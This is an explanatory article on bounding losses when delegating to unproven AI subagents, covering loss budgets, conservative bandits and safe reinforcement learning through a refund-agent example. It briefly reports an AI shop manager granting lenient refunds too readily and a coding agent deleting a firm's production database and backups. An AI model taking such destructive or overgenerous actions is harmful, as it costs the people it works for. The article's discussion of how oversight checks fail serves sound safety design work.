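# Limiting losses when delegating to unproven AI subagents, and deciding when to raise the limit

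## What does it mean to delegate with a bounded downside?

Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. An AI agent is a system that produces text and also acts through software, for instance by sending a payment or changing a file. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) covers delegation from people to AI agents, from agents to other agents, and from agents to people. An overseer is the person or system that assigns the work and bears the losses. A subagent is an AI component that does work that an overseer assigns.

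Delegating with a bounded downside means setting a limit, before the work starts, on how much the overseer can lose through the subagent. The limit matters most when the subagent is new. Tomašev and colleagues want an overseer's trust in a subagent to match its real capabilities, but a new subagent has no record from which the overseer can judge them.

For example, staff at an online shop decide which customers get refunds, and the company knows from years of records how often they get it wrong. This known way of doing the work is the baseline. The company now wants to give some of the cases to an AI agent that nobody has tested on them. The agent can pay at most $200 per refund, and a wrong refund comes to light within 60 days. The company will accept a total loss of up to $10,000, which is its loss budget.

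This set-up resembles real ones. The Shopify developer forum question *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200* comes from someone building a support agent that would pay refunds of about that size without a merchant's approval. There is reason to be careful with such agents. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which AI models ran a small shop in the company's offices, an AI manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and refunds tripled.

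### The accounting rule

For up to 60 days after the agent pays a refund, nobody knows whether the payment was right. The refund is an open result. Once someone finds it wrong, or the 60 days pass without a problem, it becomes a settled result. Exposure is the largest loss that all the open refunds together could still cause. The company can keep within its budget by following one rule before every payment:

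**realised losses + worst-case loss on open refunds ≤ $10,000**

The new refund counts among the open ones. At the start there are no losses, so the agent can have 50 refunds of $200 open at once. The account then moves like this:

| Moment | Realised losses | Exposure | Room for new refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first refund | $0 | $0 | $10,000 (50 refunds) |
| 50 refunds paid, none settled | $0 | $10,000 | none |
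| One of the 50 proves correct | $0 | $9,800 | $200 (1 refund) |
| Another proves wrong | $200 | $9,600 | $200 (still 1 refund) |
| The other 48 prove correct | $200 | $0 | $9,800 (49 refunds) |

If a refund proves correct, the company subtracts its $200 from exposure. A wrong refund's $200 moves permanently from exposure to realised losses, which leaves the sum of the two unchanged because the company already counted the worst-case loss when the agent paid the refund. The company blocks any new refund that would push this sum past $10,000, so the total loss would stay within the budget even if every open refund turned out wrong.

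*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes nearly the same rule for large groups of agents. Before each action, trusted software outside the agents assigns it a charge and adds that to the charges already on the account. If the total would exceed the budget, the software refuses the action.

Counting only the losses that have already surfaced, and stopping the agent when they reach $10,000, is simpler but fails badly with a 60-day delay. An agent that pays 100 refunds a day could pay out $1.2 million before the company learned of the first mistake. Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents that all rush to buy after the same price alert to test this kind of breaker. The group ended at 1.03 times the limit when losses were visible immediately, and at 2.2 times the limit when they became visible fifty time steps late. With only a cap on each purchase, every purchase passed its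 own check, but the group still exceeded the limit in all 300 runs.

The rule's drawback is idle capacity. If the agent pays 50 refunds on a busy Monday, the staff may have to handle every case for the next two months. In the same simulation, a budget equal to the limit allowed all the routine purchases before the rush but only 14% of those during it.

It also needs accurate bookkeeping. Suppose the company's software sends a refund to the payment processor, gets no reply, marks the refund as failed and frees the $200. If the payment then goes through, the company's books omit an open refund. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this fault and others, such as repeated messages and lost replies. It represents the budget as credits that only one holder can have at a time. For the refund agent, this means the software shouldn't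 free money just because the processor hasn't replied.

### Release and raise

Freeing $200 of the loss budget because a refund proved correct is a release. The budget is still $10,000, and the company has learned only that this one payment can no longer cause a loss. A raise enlarges the budget itself, say to $20,000, because the company infers from settled refunds that the agent will handle future ones reliably. That inference can fail even if every past refund was correct. For example, customers may discover a story that the agent always falls for, or the shop may start selling goods that the agent handles badly.

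Releases alone can carry a good subagent quite far. If every refund proves correct and takes the full 60 days to settle, the agent can pay 300 refunds in 360 days, or $60,000, and the company never has more than $10,000 at risk. But a fixed budget wears down under any agent that keeps making mistakes. With 2% of refunds wrong, the fiftieth wrong one arrives after 2,500 refunds on average. At that point the losses have exhausted the budget, an event that the mathematics of gambling and insurance calls ruin, although 2% might be a better record than the staff's. (The company here counts the whole of each wrong refund as a loss. It could count only the excess over what the staff would have lost, which would be more generous to the agent.)

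Refilling the budget after a loss also counts as raising the limit, even if it seems routine, because it increases the total the company can lose. The budgets in Mohammadi's design refill on a schedule, which limits the loss in each period but not the total over many periods. In one test, a campaign of actions spread over three periods got 72% of its volume through.

### Spending is not losing

A spending cap limits what a subagent may pay out or use up. It differs from a loss budget, and a subagent can reach either limit without reaching the other. A $10,000 spending cap on the refund agent would stop it permanently after 50 refunds of $200, even if all 50 were correct and the company had lost nothing.

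The opposite case is more dangerous. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, later recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on Railway's blog, a single request did the damage. No sensible spending cap would have blocked that request, because it cost next to nothing to send.

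Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, explain why the gap arises. An overseer often has to give an agent access to something valuable before anyone can check the work, so the possible loss depends on the value of that thing and has little to do with the agent's fee. They propose escrow for work such as a slide deck, where the customer risks only the fee. A third party holds the payment until the work passes inspection. Escrow of the fee does not help much when the agent is trading with the customer's own capital, so for those tasks they add collateral and a form of insurance.

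The worst case therefore depends mostly on what the agent can access. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that insurance can't be priced from the identity of the model alone, because the same model causes different losses for different customers and tasks. The $200 charge in the refund example is correct only if the agent has no other way to do harm. If the agent could also edit the customer database, its worst case would be far above $200, and the accounting rule would understate it.

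### How strong is the limit?

"The company will lose at most $10,000" can mean several things. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety requirements by strength, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out the main versions as formulas. Applied to the refund agent, they come to this:

- On average: the expected total loss is at most $10,000.
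- With high probability: the chance that the total loss stays within $10,000 is at least, say, 99%.
- In every possible outcome: the total loss never exceeds $10,000.

The choice greatly affects how many refunds can be open at once. If the company somehow knew that the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, each independently of the others, the expected loss on a $200 refund would be $4, and a limit on the average loss would permit 2,500 open refunds. But the chance of losing more than $10,000 would then be about 46%. A limit that must hold with 99% probability would permit about 1,800 open refunds. A limit that must hold in every outcome permits 50, whatever the error rate.

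*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the average version is particularly common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. This version suits an overseer who runs many separate trials and cares about the total, but it gives almost no protection to a company with one trial and one bank account.

The jump from 50 to 1,800 requires a known error rate and independent mistakes, and the company has neither. Worst-case accounting charges each open result at the largest loss it could cause, while statistical accounting charges open results at a loss they will exceed only with a stated small probability. Mohammadi's simulation used statistical accounting and charged each purchase at a loss it would exceed 5% of the time. With correct charges, the group stayed within its limit in all 300 runs. When a shared shock cut the recoverable share of a purchase's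 value from 75% to 25%, the group exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the accounts still looked healthy. Refund mistakes could easily cluster in the same way, since a trick that works on the agent once will probably work again the next day.

Worst-case accounting avoids both assumptions, but it still requires that the $200 cap holds, the books are complete and every wrong refund is discovered within 60 days.

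### Learning and losing at the same time

The standard model for choosing between a known option and an untried one is the multi-armed bandit. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as a gambler facing several slot machines ("arms"), each of which pays out at random from a distribution the gambler does not know. Each round, the gambler picks one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The refund company has two arms, the staff and the agent, and each customer is a round. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a tension between staying with the option that has paid best so far and exploring others that might pay more. Always taking the best arm so far does not work, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses that failure to motivate deliberate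 exploration. If the agent got its first two refunds wrong by chance, a company following this policy might never use it again, however good it was.

The gambler's regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best option in hindsight. Suppose the agent would have saved the company $3 per case compared with the staff, after subtracting its wrong refunds. If the company sends 1,000 cases to the staff and none to the agent, it loses nothing through the agent but has a regret of $3,000. So a loss budget limits the harm from trying the agent, while regret also counts the savings missed by using it too little. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) says that a learner is failing unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

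A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity, calculated from a set of results. If the first 50 settled refunds are all correct, the agent's true error rate is probably low, but not necessarily zero. An agent that errs 5.8% of the time would still get 50 in a row right about one time in twenty, so a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 5.8%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, provided that the refunds are independent and the company fixed the number of refunds to check in advance. After 300 correct refunds in a row, the upper end falls to about 1%.

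The company can get evidence from those 300 refunds only by exposing itself to possible losses, but it has no grounds for accepting that exposure until it has evidence about the agent. Wu and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Their algorithms try new options only while total earnings stay close to the baseline's.

The company could partly get around this by testing the agent in a simulation, or by letting it recommend refunds that the staff then decide. Both are worth doing, but customers behave differently once they can get real money from an agent, and Anthropic cited the limits of simulation as one reason for running an actual shop. A loss budget lets the company try the agent with real customers before knowing whether it is reliable. The company only needs to believe that it could bear to lose $10,000 if the agent turned out to be useless.

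A smaller budget makes it easier to start delegating but slows the collection of evidence. With a budget of $10,000, the company can collect 300 settled refunds of $200 in about a year if they all prove correct. With $1,000, it can have only five refunds open at a time, so collecting the same 300 would take about ten years.

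## How do conservative bandits limit the cost of trying something new?

A company that leaves most of its work with a reliable baseline can use the returns from that work to cover losses from trying something else. Wu and colleagues built a family of algorithms on this idea and called the problem the conservative bandit. Their example is a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to improve its website but can never let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level, because it needs the cash to operate.

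The bandit has one baseline arm and K new options, each of which pays rewards that vary around a fixed average. Write μ₀ for the baseline's average reward per round, and α for the share of it that the company will give up. After every round, the learner must have earned at least 1 − α of what the baseline alone would have earned by then. The budget is the room above that line:

**budget after t rounds = expected reward of the t choices so far − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t**

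The expected reward of a choice is that option's average reward, so luck does not affect the formula. The learner has to keep the budget at zero or above in every round, even if later rewards would make up for an early shortfall. This budget starts at zero, unlike the refund agent's $10,000. Each baseline round adds α × μ₀ to the budget, because it earns μ₀ and raises the required total by only (1 − α) × μ₀.

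Suppose the baseline pays 0.5 per round, α is 0.1, and a new option might pay nothing. Each baseline round then adds 0.05. A trial raises the required total by 0.45 and might earn nothing towards it, so nine baseline rounds pay for one trial:

| After round | Choice in that round | Certain reward so far | Required | Budget at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 9 | baseline | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
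| 10 | new option | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 11 | baseline | 5.00 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

### Conservative UCB

The learner does not know what the new options pay on average, so it can't calculate the budget exactly. Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with a pessimistic estimate. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a standard bandit method that ranks options by the top of their confidence intervals. An option with few trials has a wide interval and therefore a high top end, which gives the learner a reason to try it. In each round, Conservative UCB does the following:

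1. It computes a confidence interval for each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest upper end.
2. It works out what the budget would be after trying that option, valuing every trial of a new option, past and present, at the lower end of that option's interval.
3. If the result is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

In the first round of the example, the lower end of the untried option's range is zero, so trying it would reduce the budget to −0.45. The learner therefore plays the baseline, and continues to do so through round nine. In round ten, a trial would leave the budget at exactly zero, so the learner tries the option.

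The second step also updates the value of earlier trials. If an option gives high rewards over many trials, its interval narrows and the lower end rises. The learner then credits all the earlier trials at the higher value, which frees budget that it had tied up when it knew less.

This can take a long time. Suppose there are four new options, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any interval ever misses the true average is one in 10,000, and the intervals use the simplest formula in the paper. If an option's true and observed average rewards are both 0.6, it needs about 140 trials before the lower end of its interval rises above zero. At nine baseline rounds per trial, this option alone requires almost 1,300 baseline rounds.

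### What the caution costs

The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to save first and explore later. The learner plays the baseline until it has saved enough to cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB could incur over the whole period, then runs UCB without further checks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that regret is roughly √(Kn) for K options and n rounds. With four options and 10,000 rounds it is about 200, so a learner that saves 0.05 per round needs 4,000 baseline rounds. If the best new option is clearly better than the baseline, each of those rounds adds to regret, and BudgetFirst multiplies UCB's regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

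Conservative UCB has a regret of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The first term is UCB's regret without any constraint, and the second is the regret added by the constraint. If the run becomes four times as long, BudgetFirst has to build up its budget for about twice as long, while Conservative UCB's extra term hardly changes.

The difference arises because Conservative UCB builds up only enough budget to cover what the trials put at risk. The learner needs about 4L/Δ² trials to rule out an option whose average reward is Δ below the best one. When Δ is small, this takes many trials, but each loses little reward, and the proof shows that the option can use up at most about 6L/Δ of the budget in total. Dividing that by αμ₀ gives the number of baseline rounds needed to cover it. The penalty is smallest when the baseline is close to the best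 option, because the baseline rounds then lose almost nothing.

No algorithm can do much better. Wu and colleagues prove that any learner meeting the constraint has, for some set of options, regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger. This holds even if the learner only has to meet the constraint in the last round, and even if it knows the baseline's average. Not knowing that average raises one constant in Conservative UCB's bound from 6 to 7.

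The extra loss is larger if the new options' rewards can change arbitrarily. In this adversarial version, the learner counts the rewards it has actually received and tries an option only if it would stay within its loss limit even if that option returned nothing. The extra term becomes KL²/(αμ₀)², so the factor of 20 in the example becomes 400. Wu and colleagues could not say whether the problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or analysis would reduce the gap.

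They also simulated a baseline with an average reward of 0.5 against one option that averages 0.6 and three that average 0.4, with about 4,000 repetitions for each data point. Over 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB did worse than UCB when α was close to zero, and the gap closed as α grew. With α fixed at 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret came close to UCB's in longer runs. Unbalanced MOSS, an older algorithm that only has to meet the constraint at the end, had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds, so it doesn't suit an overseer who can't absorb early losses.

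### Spending less time on the baseline

Conservative UCB learns about each option separately, so it can't use a correct refund decision about a $150 jacket to help judge a similar case involving a $170 coat. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each possible action by a list of features and assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of plausible weights and tries an action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights in the set. The number of rounds in which it uses the baseline has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run, provided that the baseline earns at least some minimum reward in every round and the accepted chance of failure is fixed in advance. If that chance instead shrinks as the run gets longer, as is usual,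 the limit grows logarithmically with the length of the run.

In practice these algorithms still overuse the baseline. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) showed this with an "oracle" version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of UCB with no constraint, so the extra regret comes mostly from pessimistic estimates of the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

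Garcelon and colleagues made two changes. Their learner adds up the rewards it has received from trials and subtracts a single margin for luck, instead of assuming the worst about each option. And if the most promising option might break the loss limit, the learner takes the most promising one that stays within it, and turns to the baseline only if there is none. They tested this on 70 random problems with ten options and a million rounds. Even on the problem where the changes helped least, they cut regret by more than 51%.

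They also studied a manager who checks the total only at fixed intervals. With a check every 100 rounds, the learner in the earlier example could make ten trials immediately, earn nothing from them, and still pass by playing the baseline in the other 90 rounds. This speeds up learning, but the company must be able to carry the deficit until the check. If checks can come at any time, the learner must again satisfy the constraint in every round.

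In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) found another way that learners can be too cautious. If the baseline's average is also uncertain, a learner may compare the new option's worst case with the baseline's best case. When both estimates come from the same data, their errors partly cancel, but this comparison counts the shared error twice. Cheng's algorithm instead bounds the difference between the two options directly. In simulations of 200 rounds, this reduced the share of rounds spent on the baseline from 88.2% to 19.4%. Revaluing earlier trials with the latest evidence, while keeping any credit already established, cut it to 0.5%.

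Those figures come from runs where the learner began with 20 observations of varied actions. When all 20 came from the baseline, the direct comparison barely helped, and the learner still fell back to the baseline in 91.8% of rounds. Revaluing reduced this to 12.1%. The refund company is in this less favourable position, because it has years of records about its staff and none about the agent.

Cheng's algorithm can also start with a reserve, an amount by which the learner may fall below the required total. The reserve is the closest thing in this literature to a loss budget that the overseer sets beforehand. Old data can make the learner's estimates more accurate, but it doesn't increase the reserve, and a larger reserve isn't evidence that an option is good. An overseer likewise needs to keep the size of a budget separate from the reasons for raising it.

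A baseline round usually teaches the learner nothing about the new options, but it can be designed to. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) study a system that shows people two items, such as two answers from a language model, and learns only which one they prefer. If the system paired the baseline with itself, the preference would be random. Their algorithm's fallback is instead to pair the baseline with an option whose quality is still uncertain. This is safe under their constraint, which scores each pair by its better item, so the pair scores at least as high as the baseline.

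The refund company could do something similar by showing staff the agent's proposal beside their own decision before paying a refund. But it couldn't reuse CLUCB's safety test unchanged, because comparisons measure only how much better one option is than another. Deb and colleagues show that with this kind of feedback, the test can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the learner is given the baseline's exact value.

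### What exactly stays above the line?

Wu and colleagues' main constraint, like those of Kazerouni, Garcelon and Cheng, applies to expected rewards, so actual rewards can fall below the required level. Suppose the constraint requires an average reward of 0.45 per round, and a new option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.46 and 0 otherwise. A learner given that probability could choose the option every round without breaking the constraint. After 100 rounds, though, the actual total would be below the required 45 in nearly 40% of cases.

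Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives. Before each trial, their algorithm adds up those rewards and checks whether the total would still be high enough if the trial yielded no reward. This is the same test as in the adversarial version, and it matches the nine-for-one rule from the example except that rewards from earlier trials also count towards the next one. The constraint holds with certainty, and Du and colleagues prove that the expected regret it adds does not grow with the number of rounds.

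In the paper's simulations, the algorithms with a certain guarantee learned faster than the earlier ones, whose guarantee was only probable. They played the baseline less often, because actual rewards are usually higher than pessimistic estimates of them. The guarantee is certain only if no reward can be below zero and the baseline's reward is a known constant or at least stays within a known range.

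A constraint on the running total also lets many good rounds offset one very bad one. That may be acceptable for website revenue, but not in a medical trial, where each round is a different patient. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require the expected reward to be at least 1 − α of the baseline's in every round. Good earlier rounds then don't allow the learner to take more risk later, as *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out for a similar constraint. The learner instead mixes the baseline action with a random change small enough to keep the expected reward above this minimum. Moradipari and colleagues show that their algorithm needs this fallback only about log T times in T rounds, compared with √T for an earlier algorithm.

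Some actions, such as the dose of a drug, can change by small amounts, but a refund case goes either to the staff or to the agent. The company could still send each case to the agent with a probability of 10%. Even if the agent earned nothing, the expected reward of each case would be 90% of the baseline's. The agent would get an average of one case in ten, the same share as under the running total, much like an ordinary A/B test on a small share of traffic. But this limits only each customer's expected loss before the draw, and any customer who gets the agent bears the full effect of its mistakes.

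In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) extend the per-round constraint to many related tasks at once. They assume that the same few underlying factors determine the rewards in all tasks, so trials in one task help with the others. Their algorithm begins with slightly randomised baseline actions in every task, estimates the shared factors from the results, and then chooses the action that looks best. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of tasks, whereas the bound for learning each task separately would grow in proportion to that number.

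An overseer with several similar jobs for a subagent would benefit from such sharing if the jobs have these factors in common. The proof also assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the algorithm no longer chooses at random.

In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents chooses a joint action in each round, and the action must earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward on average across the network. This constraint allows one agent to do far worse than the baseline if the others make up for it.

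### Delayed feedback

All these algorithms see the result of each round before they choose again. In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider results that arrive late. While it waits, a learner can keep repeating a harmful choice and build up what they call a "hidden debt". Missing results can also distort the comparison the learner uses to judge when it is safe to explore more.

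Hu and colleagues' algorithm starts close to the baseline and gives a small weight to a second learner that explores. When the observed losses show that the baseline is worse than the alternatives by more than a set threshold, the algorithm doubles that weight. The threshold includes slack for results that have not arrived, and the slack grows with the square root of the total delay. Nobody knows the total delay in advance, so the algorithm estimates it and restarts with a larger estimate whenever the current one proves too low. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected loss relative to the baseline grows at most logarithmically with the total delay. In simulations with 100 options and 50,000 rounds, the gap to the baseline stayed bounded both with and without delays.

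This is a strong theoretical result, but the slack can be larger than the total possible loss. Suppose the refund company handles 100 cases a day, learns each result after 60 days, and uses a baseline that already gives 1% of cases to the agent. By the end of a year, the formula gives a slack in the millions, while the losses from that year's 36,500 cases can total at most 36,500 on the paper's scale of 0 to 1 per case. The algorithm would be safe, but it would stay near the baseline all year however good the agent was.

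A guarantee about average loss can make delay look harmless, a problem that worst-case accounting avoids. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a delay of at most D rounds adds about D/t to the bound on the average loss after t rounds. That addition shrinks towards zero as t grows, but the total loss it allows stays at about D. For an agent that pays 100 refunds a day, a 60-day delay would allow 6,000 wrong refunds, or $1.2 million, the same amount it could pay out before anyone noticed its first mistake.

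### How well does the model fit AI subagents?

The refill is the biggest difference between a conservative bandit and a fixed loss budget. Suppose each case that the staff handle is worth $10 to the company, and α is again 0.1. Every case then adds $1 to the permitted shortfall from the baseline. At 100 cases a day, that shortfall is $36,500 after one year and $73,000 after two. It grows even if the agent has shown no sign of reliability, so the constraint in effect raises the limit automatically. Each added dollar is money that the company would have earned anyway and has agreed to risk.

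The nine-for-one rule also depends on a worst reward of zero. A wrong refund costs the company $200, and each case raises the required total by $9, so one trial could use up $209 of budget, which the staff would have to handle 209 cases to earn back. If the baseline earned no surplus, as with a back-office task that only costs money, someone would have to supply the budget from outside.

An overseer could cap the total permitted shortfall at $10,000. In the theory, α must then shrink as the run gets longer so that α × μ₀ × n stays constant. Wu and colleagues call this case "trivially hard" because a constant budget can run out before the learner has found the best option. Hu and colleagues cite a related impossibility result for adversarial rewards. If a learner never loses more than a constant amount compared with one fixed option, its regret compared with another can grow in proportion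 to time.

They get around it by assuming a baseline that already tries every option now and then. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) also measures losses against a baseline that chooses at random, and limits them to an amount that grows logarithmically. For the refund company, that would mean regularly sending the agent a few cases and counting them as part of normal business. The losses on those cases would be just as real, but they would no longer count as a cost of the experiment. Without a refill or such a baseline, the outcome depends heavily on how much the overseer risks on each trial.

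Another assumption is that each option's average reward stays the same. An AI subagent's average may change when its provider updates the model or when customers learn how to fool it. Conservative UCB would then rely on confidence intervals computed from results that no longer reflect the agent's performance. Cheng does not claim that the reserve-based algorithm withstands such changes either. The test that Du and colleagues use holds up better, since it counts the next trial at its worst possible reward and makes no forecast from past trials. A change in the agent can make learning slow or useless, but it can't break the constraint as long as the worst case is correct and the results arrive on time. If they arrive late, the company also needs to count each open case at its worst possible reward.

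Finally, all these methods need a baseline that still works after a bad trial. If a subagent wrongly pays a refund, for example, staff can handle the next customer as well as before. But *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an action can leave a system in a state where even the baseline performs poorly. Returning to the baseline may then not recover the loss, however many rounds it runs.

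## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

Conservative bandits rely on a baseline that works as well after a mistake as before it, but some mistakes make the baseline worse. Suppose the refund agent can also close the accounts of customers it suspects of fraud, and it wrongly closes 1,000 accounts. The staff can take over the next morning, but many of those customers now buy elsewhere. The staff's baseline work now brings in less each day than it used to, so the company can't count on it to earn back the loss.

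Trial and error alone can't prevent irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which without trying one. Limiting such losses requires an extra assumption about the world, or help from someone who knows it better.

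### States, policies and costs

When actions have lasting effects, reinforcement learning researchers usually model the system as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, such as the number of open accounts and the refunds still pending. The learner chooses an action and receives a reward. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A bandit is the special case with only one state.

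A constrained Markov decision process also attaches a cost to each action and limits the total. In the standard version, which Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, take as their starting point, the learner looks for the policy with

**the highest expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d**

where d is the budget. The constraint limits only the average, so a policy can satisfy it even if it sometimes loses far more than d. Suppose a run is one year of the agent's work and d is $10,000:

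| Policy | Loss in 19 runs out of 20 | Loss in the other run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Erratic | $1,000 | $160,000 | $8,950 |

Both policies satisfy the constraint, and the erratic one has the lower average loss. But each year it would give the company a one in 20 chance of losing 16 times its budget, and the company might not survive to benefit from the years with low losses.

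Averages can hide large losses even when chance plays no part in what an action does. Sootla and colleagues trained software to balance a double pendulum, a task in which the starting position and the actions fully determine the outcome. Methods that limited the average cost kept costs low from some starting positions but let them run high from others. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the best policy under an average limit can go arbitrarily far over a limit that applies at every moment.

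### Comparing whole policies with the baseline

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* adapts the conservative bandit's rule to systems with states. Garcelon and colleagues rejected several versions of the rule, including one under which the learner's actual rewards could never fall below the required share of the baseline's. No learner can guarantee that, because even the best policy can earn too little by chance. The version they chose compares the total reward expected from the policies used so far, run in sequence, with the total expected from the baseline if it had run from the beginning.

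Their algorithm works in episodes of many steps. At the start of each one, it does the following:

1. It uses the data so far to work out a range of plausible models of the environment.
2. It finds the policy that would earn the most if the most favourable of these models were true.
3. It estimates pessimistically what this policy and all the earlier ones would earn.
4. If the total would still be at least 1 − α of the baseline's, it runs the new policy for the episode. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

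Garcelon and colleagues tested this on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items, using 100 runs of 70,000 steps each. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. They counted violations over the first 15,000 steps. In that period, the algorithm never broke the constraint at any value of α, while the same learner without the constraint broke it often, especially when α was small.

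The proof assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually leads back to every state. In the shop, this would mean that customers whose accounts the agent closed always come back eventually. The proof therefore covers temporary damage but not permanent damage. Even when damage is temporary, the number of steps spent on the baseline can grow with the square root of the length of the run, whereas Conservative UCB needs a roughly constant number. The bound also gets worse the longer the system can take to return from one state to another.

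### Expanding from settings known to be safe

Another approach is to avoid unsafe trials altogether. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for tuning systems when even one result below a safety threshold is unacceptable. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the flight controllers of small four-rotor drones.

The tuning begins with a controller that is known to fly safely. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts how well untested settings would perform, with a range of uncertainty around each prediction. SafeOpt classifies a setting as safe only if even the low end of its range is above the threshold. It narrows the safe settings to those that might be the best and those whose results might show that further settings are safe. It then tests the one with the most uncertain performance, updates the model and repeats.

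The refund company could use the same idea to decide how large a refund the agent may approve. Suppose it accepts an error rate of up to 5% and knows that raising the maximum refund by $10 adds at most one percentage point to the error rate. If tests at $20 show an error rate of at most 2%, the company can safely raise the maximum to $50. If tests at $50 show at most 3%, it can raise the maximum to $70. If the error rate at $70 might be as high as 5%, the company has to stop there, even if the agent would do well with refunds of $150.

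SafeOpt's safety depends on nearby settings performing similarly. If fraudsters ignore refunds below $60 and target everything above, the error rate could jump between $50 and $70, and the first test at $70 would already be unsafe. SafeOpt also needs at least one safe setting to start from. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) points out that SafeOpt suits problems where decisions don't change the state, and that this restriction allows a simpler algorithm with stronger guarantees. SafeOpt can help an overseer choose a setting for a subagent, but it doesn't account for the consequences of a long series of actions.

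### Making the remaining budget part of the state

A policy for an ordinary constrained process depends on the current state but not on how much the run has already cost, so it behaves the same way with $10,000 left as with $100 left. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that such a policy must either be too cautious throughout or risk exceeding the limit.

Sootla and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. In its simplest form, the update is:

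**remaining budget after an action = remaining budget before it − cost of the action**

If the remaining budget falls below zero, the learner receives a penalty at every step from then on. An ordinary learning algorithm can then learn to take fewer risks as the budget shrinks. With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, provided some policy can do so and costs are never negative. In practice, the penalty has to be finite.

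On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40, the average run used about 38, and 95% of runs used no more than 39.4 to 39.7, depending on the penalty. When the researchers hid the remaining budget from the learner, it left much of the budget unused and did the task worse. On a harder robot navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the limit. Sootla and colleagues also trained a single policy on random budgets between 5 and 100. It could then work with different budgets without retraining, which would be convenient for an overseer who expects to raise the budget later.

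All of this applies only to the finished policy. Sauté RL doesn't prevent the learner from exceeding the budget while it trains, so training has to happen in a simulation or somewhere else where losses don't matter. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule during training can reduce these violations.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text. Its system, InferenceGuard, tracks a safety budget while a language model writes an answer and steers the model towards continuations that stay within the budget. The paper proves that an ideal policy is safe with probability one, but the working system can fall short because it searches only a limited number of continuations and relies on learned estimates. Its measured safety rate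 was 91.04% on the model Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3.

#### Keeping enough to get out

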